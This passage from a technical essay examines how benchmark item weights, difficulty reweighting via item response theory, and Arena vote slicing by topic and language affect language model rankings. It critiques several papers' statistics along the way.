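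Suppose there are K units, which might be items or slices, with scores q₁ to q_K. Each weight averages 1/K. Its variance, and the covariance between any two weights, are

Var(wᵢ) = (1/K)(1 − 1/K) / (Kα + 1)

Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) = −(1/K²) / (Kα + 1)

The covariance is negative because one unit can gain weight only if others lose it. The overall score is Σwᵢqᵢ, so its variance is the sum of every qᵢ² times the variance of its weight, plus every product qᵢqⱼ times the covariance. Collecting the terms gives

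Var(S) = ((1/K)Σqᵢ² − q̄²) / (Kα + 1) = σ² / (Kα + 1)

where q̄ is the plain average of the scores and σ² is the variance between units. The same formula applies to the gap between two models if each qᵢ is the gap on a unit.

For items scored right or wrong, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. With 1,200 items, 60% accuracy and α = 1, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.24/1,201), or 1.4 points. The textbook standard error for an average of 1,200 such items, √(0.24/1,200), is also 1.4 points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for language model benchmarks, Miller (2024) considers bootstrapping unnecessary in simple cases like this one because the formula gives the same result.

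Shifts of 10% are compatible with a spread of 1.4 points because they are the extremes of a very large number of draws. Among 100,000 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest typically each lie about 4.4 standard deviations from the middle. They would be about 12 points apart for a model with 60% accuracy and about 10 points apart for one with 80% accuracy. With only 1,000 draws, the 60% model's range would be about 9 points. The biggest shift is therefore a poor summary, since running more draws tends to increase it.

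The formula also accounts for the study's other patterns. Ailem and colleagues noticed that the range was similar for all models on a benchmark, and inferred that it was a property of the benchmark. The formula predicts this similarity, since √(p(1 − p)) falls by only 13% as accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. It would also produce the narrower range for CNN/Daily Mail if ROUGE scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points between articles. Right-or-wrong scores vary far more because each is either 0 or 100.

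The swaps on ANLI also look less dramatic, because random weights will put each of two models with exactly the same score ahead about half the time. If exactly one of the two models is right on 18% of the items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 1.2 points. A swap rate between 45% and 55% then means that the models were within about 0.15 points of each other, or two right answers out of 1,200. On CNN/Daily Mail, a swap rate below 0.01% means that the gap between every pair was at least 3.7 standard errors.

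The check can show whether a lead exceeds the noise, but not whether the lead would hold if the models were used for something else. The ANLI leaders were tied, so listing them first and second on a leaderboard would have been misleading.

### Why random item weights never leave the original mix

Drawing at random from all possible weightings covers few uses because it changes the weights of individual items a lot but the total weights of large groups of items hardly at all.

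Randomly reweighting individual items can change their weights a lot while barely changing the total weight of a large topic. With 1,200 items and α = 1, the heaviest item in a typical draw has nearly eight times its equal share, and the effective sample size falls by half. But if 600 of the items are about mathematics, some gain weight and others lose it, and the changes nearly cancel out. Mathematics keeps between 47% and 53% of the total weight in 95% of draws. A fall to 25% would be a modest change for a real user, but it is 17 standard deviations from the mean, so even a hundred billion draws won't produce it.

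Lowering α makes the weights more unequal, but it doesn't solve the problem.

| α | Typical effective sample size, of 1,200 | Standard deviation of a 60% score | Weight of a topic with half the items, in 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,091 | 0.4 points | 49% to 51% |
| 1 | 600 | 1.4 points | 47% to 53% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 4.5 points | 41% to 59% |

At α = 0.1, the draws reduce the benchmark's effective size by about nine tenths but still leave the topic with roughly half the weight. The spread in scores at this setting also has no clear interpretation, because only α = 1 reproduces the sampling error of 1,200 independent items.

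Rubin himself saw a version of this difficulty. *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference* (Aitkin, 2008) quotes two of his doubts about the method. One is whether it is reasonable to assume that the sample already contains every possible value. The other is whether values that are close together should have independent probabilities, when they would probably become more or less common together. The same happens with prompts when the use of a model changes. If a tutoring company starts sending a model more algebra, all kinds of algebra question become more common at once, a change that independent item weights rule out.

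The Bayesian bootstrap works well for its original purpose despite these doubts. Aitkin drew 1,000 samples of 40 family incomes from a population of 648 and calculated a 95% interval for the mean from each. The Bayesian bootstrap's intervals contained the true mean 92.7% of the time, compared with 94.5% for standard intervals, and adjusting for the intervals' length removed the difference.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual error bars are generally much too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. It includes a tool-use benchmark with only 20. Random weights don't help with a benchmark that small. If a model gets all 20 questions right, it scores 100% under every weighting, so its score looks certain.

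### Weights on a few slices

Applying the same random weighting to slices gives a very different result. The table uses the earlier benchmark of 1,000 mathematics, coding and writing items, on which Model A leads Model B by half a point. It compares uniform random weights on the items with uniform random weights on the three slices. For the items, it assumes that one model is right and the other wrong on 18% of them.

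| Units that receive random weights | Standard deviation of A's score | Standard deviation of the gap | Draws in which A leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 1.5 points | 1.3 points | 65% |
| 3 slices | 6.2 points | 5.1 points | 27% |

The difference comes from the formula's divisor, Kα + 1, which drops from 1,001 to 4 when slices are weighted instead of single items. Scores vary much less between slices than between items, because averaging within a slice removes most of the variation, but this does not offset the smaller divisor. The leader also changes partly because random slice weights are centred on a third for each slice, and Model B is already ahead at those equal weights.

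Random weights on slices move the overall score more than random weights on items only if the models really do better on some slices than on others. If the 1,000 items were split at random into three equal slices, the slices' scores would differ only by chance, and random weights on the slices would move the overall score no more than random weights on items do. A random split is therefore a good control for any way of slicing the benchmark.

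Drawing slice weights uniformly at random isn't a forecast of how people use models either, since it makes a user who wants only writing help as likely as one who wants an even mix, but it does include both users. The same calculation works for a combined index, with whole benchmarks in place of slices.

### Items that come in groups

Random item weights can also understate the noise, because the items are weighted as if they were drawn independently, and in many benchmarks they are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong, so a second question on the same passage adds less information than one on a new passage.

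Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. It starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for items in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(qᵢ − q̄)(qⱼ − q̄)

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. If scores within groups are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If all items in a group always have the same score, each group counts as a single observation. Miller computed both kinds of error for Anthropic models.

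| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Information is proportional to the inverse square of the standard error, so DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. If the random-weight check drew a separate weight for each DROP question, many leads would look safe when they weren't. Drawing one weight per passage and using it for all of that passage's questions fixes this.

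The passages that define these groups existed before any model answered a question, whereas Ailem and colleagues derived their clusters from the models' answers. Miller also leaves the score unchanged. Correlation between items is a reason to widen the error bars, but not by itself a reason to change the weights.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) reweights prompts by grouping those with similar embeddings. It uses the language models' answers only to estimate the number of groups. Its statistical model assumes that all prompts in a group have the same chance of success, and it gives each group equal weight in the average. A prompt in a group of ten therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a prompt in a group by itself.

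The method was tested on four sets of adversarial prompts, which are written to make a model misbehave. Each prompt was run 25 times on two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. The method's errors in predicting held-out results were 4% to 73% smaller than those of a plain average. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The ranking reversed in one of the four sets, which consists of attacks using terminal control codes. With equal weights on the prompts, these attacks succeeded 31% of the time against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. With equal weights on embedding-based groups, the success rates were 26% and 24%. When Llewellyn and colleagues used human labels to define the groups, the rates were 20% and 23%, making Pythia the more vulnerable model. The original 10-point gap was uncertain because the ordinary 95% intervals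 for the two models overlapped. But both groupings reduced it sharply, which suggests that much of it came from a few large families of similar attacks.

Whether the grouped figures are better depends on why the benchmark contains near-duplicates. If its makers happened to write thirty variants of one attack and two of another, it makes sense to count each family once. But if the prompts come from real traffic, thirty similar refund requests should still count as thirty. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest that their correction makes results less sensitive to the mix of tasks in a benchmark. The correction does reduce the influence of duplicates, but weighting groups equally is still an assumption about the target distribution.

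Modelling noise more accurately doesn't necessarily change rankings. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek modelled the extra variation between repeated runs of AI agents on two benchmarks, AIME 2025 and Toolathlon. Standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty, but the rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995. *SOTA or Luck?* (November 2026) resamples a leaderboard's tasks to estimate each model's chance of holding each rank, a purpose that suits the ordinary bootstrap it uses.

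*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses a newer design that separates noise from deliberate reweighting. It covers five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, with between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is easier for one group of test takers than for another of equal ability. Here the groups are model families such as Qwen and Llama, and the new weights favour items that are similarly difficult for equally able models from different families.

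The study splits the models into two halves by who released them, derives the weights from one half, and applies them to the other. This avoids the circularity of ranking models using clusters built from their own answers. The study also compares the result with matched random subsets of items, to show how much reordering comes from using fewer items. Both precautions would suit any study of item weights. The weights preserve the benchmark's mix of item groups and of easy and hard items, so a change in either mix can't explain reordering beyond the random baseline.

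## Reweighting by difficulty

Benchmark prompts are usually labeled by topic but seldom by difficulty, so few leaderboard readers know how much of a score comes from easy prompts. Two models that both handle routine requests may differ a lot on difficult ones, yet they will score nearly the same on a benchmark made mostly of routine requests. Sun and colleagues, who proved the earlier bound for weights that follow difficulty, analyze this problem in detail.

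A benchmark can be described by how it distributes weight across difficulties from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If Δ(z) is the gap between two models on items of difficulty z, their gap on the benchmark is the average of Δ over the benchmark's difficulties. Their gap in a particular use is the average of the same Δ over the difficulties that come up in that use. This treats items of equal difficulty as interchangeable, so a hard geometry problem and an equally hard legal question count the same, even if one model is much better at law.

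### Estimating difficulty from right and wrong answers

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test takers together. In the one-parameter version, a test taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%, and if ability is one unit lower, it is 27%. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best account for the observed answers. For multiple-choice items, Sun and colleagues add a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses.

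They ran 12 language models on 21 benchmarks, with 4 to 32 attempts per item. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters and came from all levels of a public leaderboard, since equally strong models would reveal little about which items are harder. For four benchmarks of AI agents, they used published results for 15 to 66 models. The difficulty estimates barely depended on any one of the 12 models. Refitting without one gave estimates that correlated with the originals at 0.91 or higher.

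They prefer this method to counting failures because they think difficulty should also depend on how capable the failing models are. But under the one-parameter model, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on its total number of right answers when every model attempts every item equally often and there is no guessing floor. An item solved only by strong models and one solved only by weak models get the same difficulty if their totals match. The resulting scale orders items by failure rate and changes only the spacing between them.

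If A has more ability than B, the formula also gives A a better chance of a correct answer at every difficulty. A therefore dominates B, and no reweighting by difficulty can put B ahead. Reversals can happen only when real models depart from the formula. On single items, the model with the lower overall score did better in 4% of comparisons on AIME24 and 26% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Some of these departures are due to luck and some to topic. Reweighting by difficulty can reverse a ranking only if the departures follow difficulty, with one model better on easy items and the other on hard ones.

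### How much a shift in difficulty can change a gap

The paper's main theorem is the earlier bound, under which the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the target distribution by at most L × W.

L limits how fast the gap between the two models changes along the scale. If L is 0.5, the gap can change by at most 50 points from one end to the other. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest average distance the weight has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half the weight has to move by 0.2 and the rest stays in place, W is 0.1. The bound holds because moving a share of the weight by a distance d changes the overall gap by at most that share times L × d, and adding up all the moves gives L × W.

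MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, lies 0.164 from an even spread of difficulty. With L at 0.5, the distortion is at most 0.5 × 0.164, or 8.2 points. A model that leads by more than that under an even spread must also lead on MATH-500. Likewise, a model that leads by more than 8.2 points on MATH-500 must also lead under an even spread. This second result is more useful in practice because people can see the lead on the benchmark but not the lead under an even spread.

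These guarantees don't cover chance variation between runs. A second version of the theorem adds √(2 ln(2/δ)/(nk)), where k is the number of runs per item and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 500 items, eight runs and 95% confidence, this term adds 4.3 points, for a total of 12.5. With a single run it adds 12.1 points, for a total of 20.3, which is larger than the gap between most neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

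The bigger obstacle is that Sun and colleagues don't estimate L for any pair of models, and the value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Without an estimate of L, W shows how far a benchmark is from a target but not whether that distance matters for a particular comparison.

### Twenty-five benchmarks against an even spread

To measure W, Sun and colleagues rescale each benchmark's item difficulties to run from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), sort them, and pair them in order with the same number of evenly spaced points. W is the average distance between each item and its paired point. Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a W of 0.10 or more. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, had the highest W, and CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, had the lowest.

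| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Most distortion if L is 0.5 | Longest stretch without items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 8.9 points | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 8.2 points | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 7.4 points | 0.165 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 0.080 | 4.0 points | 0.066 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.036 | 1.8 points | 0.113 |

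The last column shows a limit on any reweighting, which can't add weight where a benchmark has no items. CORE-Bench Hard's items are spread almost evenly by difficulty overall, but more than a tenth of its scale is empty. On AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, the longest empty stretch is 0.217. Filling it requires new items, which Sun and colleagues produce by having a language model rewrite existing ones to be harder or easier.

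An appendix describes a way to bring a benchmark's distribution of difficulty closer to a chosen target by dropping items. The evaluator decides how many items to keep, marks that many points on the difficulty scale, spaced according to the target, and keeps the nearest unused item to each point. Sun and colleagues tried this on eight mathematics benchmarks with an even spread of difficulty as the target. They compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the models' ranking by average score on the other seven benchmarks.

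Average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.802 to 0.848. Dropping the same number of items at random left tau at 0.801, so the gain didn't come from having fewer items. But more than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where tau rose from 0.455 to 0.667. Three of the eight benchmarks showed no change.

The paper doesn't identify any pair of models whose order reversed, but its Minerva-Math figures imply that at least seven pairs did. Of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 models, the number ordered differently from the reference ranking fell from 18 to 11. Some of this change is probably noise, since random pruning also raised tau on this benchmark, to 0.514. The reference ranking comes from other mathematics benchmarks, each with its own uneven mix of difficulties, so closer agreement with it suggests that Minerva-Math became more like those benchmarks,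 but not necessarily that it better reflects how anyone uses the models.

### Is an even spread neutral?

Sun and colleagues offer the even spread as a default for evaluators who know nothing about the difficulties that matter to them, and they support it with a theorem. The theorem assumes that an evaluator knows the average gap along the scale but not where on the scale the gap occurs. For each target, some arrangement of the gap makes the leader's advantage look smallest. The even spread is the only target for which this smallest advantage is as large as the average gap.

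Suppose Model A leads by 20 points on the harder half of the scale and ties on the easier half. An even spread of weight gives it a lead of 10 points. A target with 70% of its weight on the easier half gives a lead of 6, and one with 70% on the harder half gives 14. If A's 20-point lead were on the easier half instead, the 6 and 14 would swap, and the even spread would still give 10.

The theorem is correct, but its premise already contains the recommended distribution. The premise is that the average gap along the scale is known, and that average is the gap under an even spread. If the known average used some other smooth distribution, the same argument would lead to that one instead.

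The scale in item response theory is also arbitrary, as psychometricians have known since at least the 1970s and as Wallmark and Wiberg (2025) restate in *The Bit Scale*. Any stretching that preserves the order of the test takers can also preserve every predicted chance of success, so it fits the data equally well. In the one-parameter model, equal steps on the usual scale multiply the odds of success by equal factors. This makes the scale convenient, but it doesn't give a user a reason to care equally about each step.

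Suppose someone relabels every difficulty z as z². The items stay in the same order and the ends stay at 0 and 1. But half of an even spread on the new scale lies above 0.5, which is 0.71 on the old one, so the top 29% of the old scale gets half the weight. Measured on the old scale, the two even spreads are 0.167 apart, slightly more than the distance between MATH-500 and the old even spread.

The evaluator could even use each item's rank as its difficulty. The items in any benchmark without ties would then be evenly spaced, and equal weighting would be the neutral choice. Wallmark and Wiberg propose a less arbitrary scale, measured in bits of information, but they derive it from the items in the test. The scale stretches wherever the test has many items, so it can't serve as an independent standard for how item difficulties should be distributed.

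Rescaling each benchmark to its own easiest and hardest items creates two further problems. First, one extreme item can make a benchmark look lopsided. Four items with difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 are 0.24 from an even spread, but removing the hardest and rescaling the rest puts them at 0, 0.5 and 1, which is only 0.11 away. Second, the even spread is a different target for every benchmark, since the midpoint of a school science test is far easier than the midpoint of a mathematics olympiad.

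The even spread is a reasonable extra check on a ranking, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that it is best for everyone. But even rough records of the prompts people send are a better basis for the weights.

### Giving hard questions more credit

Other researchers have reordered real models by giving more credit for hard questions. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scored 30 models on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks, using a method modelled on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. The method splits each question's difficulty score equally among the models that solved it, and each model's competence score among the questions it failed. It repeats both steps until the scores stabilize. If two questions have the same difficulty score, one solved by 3 models gives each of them five times as much credit as one solved by 15.

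The new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.849 with the ranking by accuracy, so about 33 of the 435 pairs of models changed order, most of them close neighbours. For instance, GPT-4o had higher accuracy than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Gemini ranked above it in the new ranking because it answered more of the medium and hard questions correctly.

A stranger case is Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model with 20.2% accuracy, which ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite with 30.5%. Qwen2-0.5B solved 5.5% of the hard questions, and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved 2.4%. Well over half of the questions are multiple choice with at most ten options, so blind guessing on them succeeds at least 10% of the time. The method doesn't correct for guessing, so lucky guesses may have raised the model's rank. The difficulty scores seem sound, since they agreed with the consensus of human judges 90% of the time, but that agreement doesn't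 show how much extra credit harder questions should earn.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 3,000 models by estimated ability instead of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 23% of the models moved more than ten places, and on HellaSwag 31% did. Ten places is a small move in a list this long, about a third of one percent of its length, and many of the models must have tied on accuracy on GSM8K, which has only 1,319 questions.

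Li and colleagues attribute the changes in ranking to difficulty. In their example, two models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, but the one that did better on hard items got an ability estimate of 1.2 and the other got 0.6. Their statistical model has three parameters per item, however, and this difference comes from discrimination, which measures how sharply an item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The hard items in the example were also the more discriminating ones. If all items discriminated equally and guessing were impossible, the estimate would depend only on how many items a model got right, not which ones. The guessing parameter even gives less weight to a right answer on an item far above a model's level, because it looks like luck.

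Weighting by discrimination seems to reduce noise. Rankings from two random halves of WinoGrande had a Spearman correlation of 0.981 when models were ranked by ability and 0.943 when they were ranked by accuracy. But an item can separate models well without resembling anything a user would ask.

### Weights that pull models apart

On a saturated benchmark, where most models score near the top, an evaluator may want weights that separate the models more clearly. *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks* (Etzine, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a metric, EMDM, for this purpose. A baseline model, Mistral 7B, answers every item twice, the second time with the item and its answer included among the examples in the prompt. GPT-4 judges the reasoning. EMDM sorts the items into 16 categories by whether the answer and the reasoning were right on each attempt. An optimiser then gives each category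 a weight between 0.1 and 2.0, with more weight for categories on which other models often disagree.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the categories with the top weight contain 159 of 1,166 items (14%) but receive 72% of the total weight. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size to about 290. Mistral 7B's gap behind GPT-4o grows from 16 points to 40, partly by construction, because the most heavily weighted items are ones that Mistral 7B got wrong. Reweighting also changes some rankings. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Llama 3.1 8B moves from just behind Mixtral 8x7B to ahead of it.

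The choice of baseline can decide who wins. Etzine and colleagues rescored ARC-Challenge with three different baselines:

| Weights | Qwen2-1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 71% | 79% |
| Baseline Qwen2-1.5B | 40% | 64% |
| Baseline Mistral 7B | 51% | 50% |
| Baseline GPT-3.5 | 46% | 52% |

Mistral 7B loses only when the weights are based on its own mistakes. Etzine and colleagues write that Qwen2-1.5B then gets a higher score "than it merits". They advise using the weakest model in the comparison as the baseline, as long as it isn't too weak.

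Difficulty weights like these can help track small improvements between versions of one model, since items that every version gets right give no information about progress. But they are a poor guide for choosing a model. If three models each handle 97% of a help desk's requests, the company should see three scores of 97%. If the weights spread those scores over 40 points, the differences would mostly reflect performance on requests that customers rarely send.

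## Changing the mix of topics, languages and users

Most people know what they ask about and in which language, though few could say how difficult their prompts are. The richest data on topic and language comes from leaderboards that rank models by people's votes. The mix of prompts on such a leaderboard depends on who uses it and what they type, not on anyone's design.

The best-known site where people vote on language models' answers is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena until January 2026. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, participants range from AI enthusiasts and students to researchers and developers, and can vote as often as they like. Someone who votes a hundred times therefore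 has a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each language model gets a score R, and the chance that model i beats model j is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of a test item. A model with a 50-point lead wins 57% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that fitting the statistical model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

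With the best-fitting scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. So if every pair of models is compared equally often, ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by win rate. A win rate is an average over votes, so a model's overall win rate is the average of its win rates on each slice, weighted by that slice's share of the model's votes.

Suppose Model A beats Model B in 70% of votes on software prompts and 45% of votes on everything else. If 30% of the votes concern software, A wins 52.5% overall and ranks higher. If less than 20% do, B ranks higher. A's score is 147 points above B's on software and 35 points below it elsewhere. With 30% of votes on software, the weighted average of those gaps is a 20-point lead for A, but scoring the pooled votes gives a 17-point lead.

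Arena reweights its votes because it shows some models more often than others, as *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains. This correction doesn't change the mix of voters and prompts. Arena also publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, but it comes from confidence intervals and covers only sampling error, not the effect of changing that mix.

The mix can also change when the operator changes which votes it counts. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on May 12, 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary single-model chats, some of which it converts into battles between two models. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena adjusted for two voting biases in these battles, including a preference for the answer on the left, and warned that scores might shift slightly.

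A model's score can also depend on when people voted. In 2023, LMSYS found that the March version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Mostly different people had voted on the two versions, because Arena had replaced the March version with the June one, so LMSYS listed a change in users as a possible explanation. It then brought the March version back and collected 1,000 new votes. The March version still did well, which makes a change in users less likely to be the full explanation.

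Giving each model a single score is a simplification even when the mix is stable. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this simplification on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by the two models' results against other models. Votes between closely related models were generally more lopsided than the scores predicted. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the scores are more reliable for ranking models than for predicting exact odds.

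### What people ask on Arena

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes cast on 53 models between April and July 2025. They had a language model briefly describe each prompt, grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters, and sorted the clusters into 53 topics.

About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI. More than 1,000 were just greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of these cases. Users asked 205 times, in slightly different wordings, how many r's are in "strawberry". Each of these votes counts as much as a vote on a legal question or a piece of code.

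Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate within each topic and compared the result with the overall ranking. Spearman's rho was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for web page development and 0.60 for data processing.

Some of these differences are noise. An average topic has about 70 decisive votes per model, so its win rate has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Jung and colleagues smoothed the rates to allow for small samples, but they didn't compare the topics with random groups of prompts of the same size.

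The most striking case is minimax-m1, which ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. The gap between its win rates in mathematics and elsewhere was more than 8 standard errors, which is too large to be noise. With 53 models and 53 topics, there are 2,809 such gaps, and the largest would be around 3.6 standard errors by chance.

The dataset also includes eight Claude models. None ranks in the overall top 20, but three rank in the top five for data processing. This fits a pattern that Bakshi and colleagues found in the same data, in which related models tend to do unusually well or badly on the same topics. Giving a topic more weight may therefore raise or lower several of one developer's models at once.

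A model can also win votes in a topic without being the most accurate. Jung and colleagues had two language models check answers to mathematical questions and kept the cases where the checkers agreed. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. Minimax-m1 ranked fourth in mathematics on accuracy, so some of its lead in votes came from how it presented its answers. A company that only needs correct calculations would have to change the scoring rule as well as the weights.

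### Languages and small slices

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) divided the same release by language. They used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one global Bradley–Terry ranking and 388 others for languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these.

The top five models in the global ranking moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the rankings for individual language families. Grok-4 ranked third globally but last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking combines groups of voters who agree among themselves but disagree with the other groups.

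That may be partly true, but much of their evidence would look similar without any conflict. They report that 72.28% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another voter chose the opposite way between the same two models. (Their abstract gives the share as "nearly two-thirds", which is too low if 72.28% is right.) Suppose every voter in every language has the same 60% chance of preferring Model A to Model B. Out of 100 votes, the 40 for B cancel 40 of the 60 for A, so 80 votes cancel even though the groups don't differ. By a rough calculation, a single ranking based on the global scores would lead to about three quarters of the votes cancelling, which is close to the reported figure.

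The paper also claims that the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable, because a 50-point gap gives the higher-rated model only a 53% chance of winning. The standard Elo formula gives 57%. In that formula, 400 points multiply the odds by 10, as Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* explains, but the paper's conversion table multiplies them by e, or about 2.7. The mistake is easy to make, since Arena has described its scores as coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1,000, without stating the base.

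| Gap in the global ranking | Standard formula | The paper's table formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 57% | 53% |
| 268 points (1st to 50th) | 82% | 66% |
| 277 points (1st to 52nd) | 83% | 67% |

Moondra and colleagues report that the global ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance in 10.3% of votes. The formula in their table gives at most 67%, even for the widest gap, so their scores must fit a different formula.

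The 50-point gap comes from Arena's website in May 2026, which listed many more models. In the paper's data, the first and fiftieth models are 268 points apart. Even a small gap can be statistically clear if there are enough votes. In a fit of the same release in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the 95% confidence intervals are 1118 to 1131 for the leader and 1055 to 1067 for the tenth model.

Small slices of the data cause the most problems. Moondra and colleagues measure how strongly a group's voters agree by the distance between its highest and lowest scores, and report that this spread is about a hundred times larger for language groups than for all voters together. That would be a spread of 27,700 points, or odds of about 10⁶⁹ to 1 that a voter prefers the best model to the worst, which is a stronger preference than any real group of voters has.

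Such numbers arise because a group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking. With 50 votes and 52 models, the average model appears in about two votes. If it wins both, no finite score fits best, because raising the score always improves the fit. By comparison, Arena doesn't list a model until it has at least 1,000 votes.

Sparse votes can also leave some language models with no chain of comparisons between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model needs such a chain linking every language model to every other. Moondra and colleagues give an example from Italian creative writing, where two pairs of models had votes within each pair but none between the pairs, and the fitted ranking still put all four in order.

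A better test compares each language group with a random group of the same number of votes, since small samples affect random groups too. Moondra and colleagues include random groups in their charts and report that language groups have substantially wider spreads. This suggests language matters, but they don't report how much of the spread remains after accounting for group size. The comparison also can't rule out the influence of a few prolific voters, because the data doesn't identify who cast each vote.

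The same caution applies to the changes in rank. If the language-family rankings were random shuffles, a top-five model would move by 22 to 26 places on average. The observed figure is 5 to 14, so the families largely agree. Grok-4's fall is weak evidence of a language effect because few of its votes would have come from Afro-Asiatic languages. The model joined Arena late in the period, and its score in LMArena's fit has about five times the variance of the leader's, which implies roughly a fifth as many votes.

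### Portfolios of rankings

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a portfolio, a small set of rankings chosen to suit different voters. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the losing model no more than a set chance of winning, and a portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does. One of their algorithms builds a portfolio by repeatedly adding the ranking that covers the most votes not yet covered.

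Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. Moondra and colleagues take this to mean that the vast majority of users belong to one of five preference clusters.

But a portfolio gets credit for a vote if any of its rankings predicted it correctly, and nobody has to choose that ranking beforehand. If one ranking gives A a 100% chance of beating B and another gives B a 100% chance of beating A, together they cover every vote between the two, even if people vote at random. Five rankings that list the models in random orders, each with near-total confidence, would cover about 97% of the votes (all but 1/32). A result of 96% is therefore not evidence of five clusters.

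The rankings the algorithm picked support this reading. One portfolio of five rankings covers Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. A stricter threshold adds Latin. Extreme scores are most likely in small slices like these, and the algorithm tested them on the same votes it used to choose them.

They also build portfolios of models. A portfolio of six covered 61% of votes, compared with 21% for the top six models in the global ranking. These figures depend on the same small-slice rankings, which they use to infer each voter's opinion of models the voter never saw.

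The idea behind portfolios is still sensible. A company with Thai and Dutch customers could use a different model for each, and since it knows each customer's language, it would know which ranking to apply. This would be justified only if a Thai ranking predicted new Thai votes better than the global ranking does. Fitting the rankings on half of the votes and testing them on the other half would show whether it does.

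### Voters by age, ethnicity and politics

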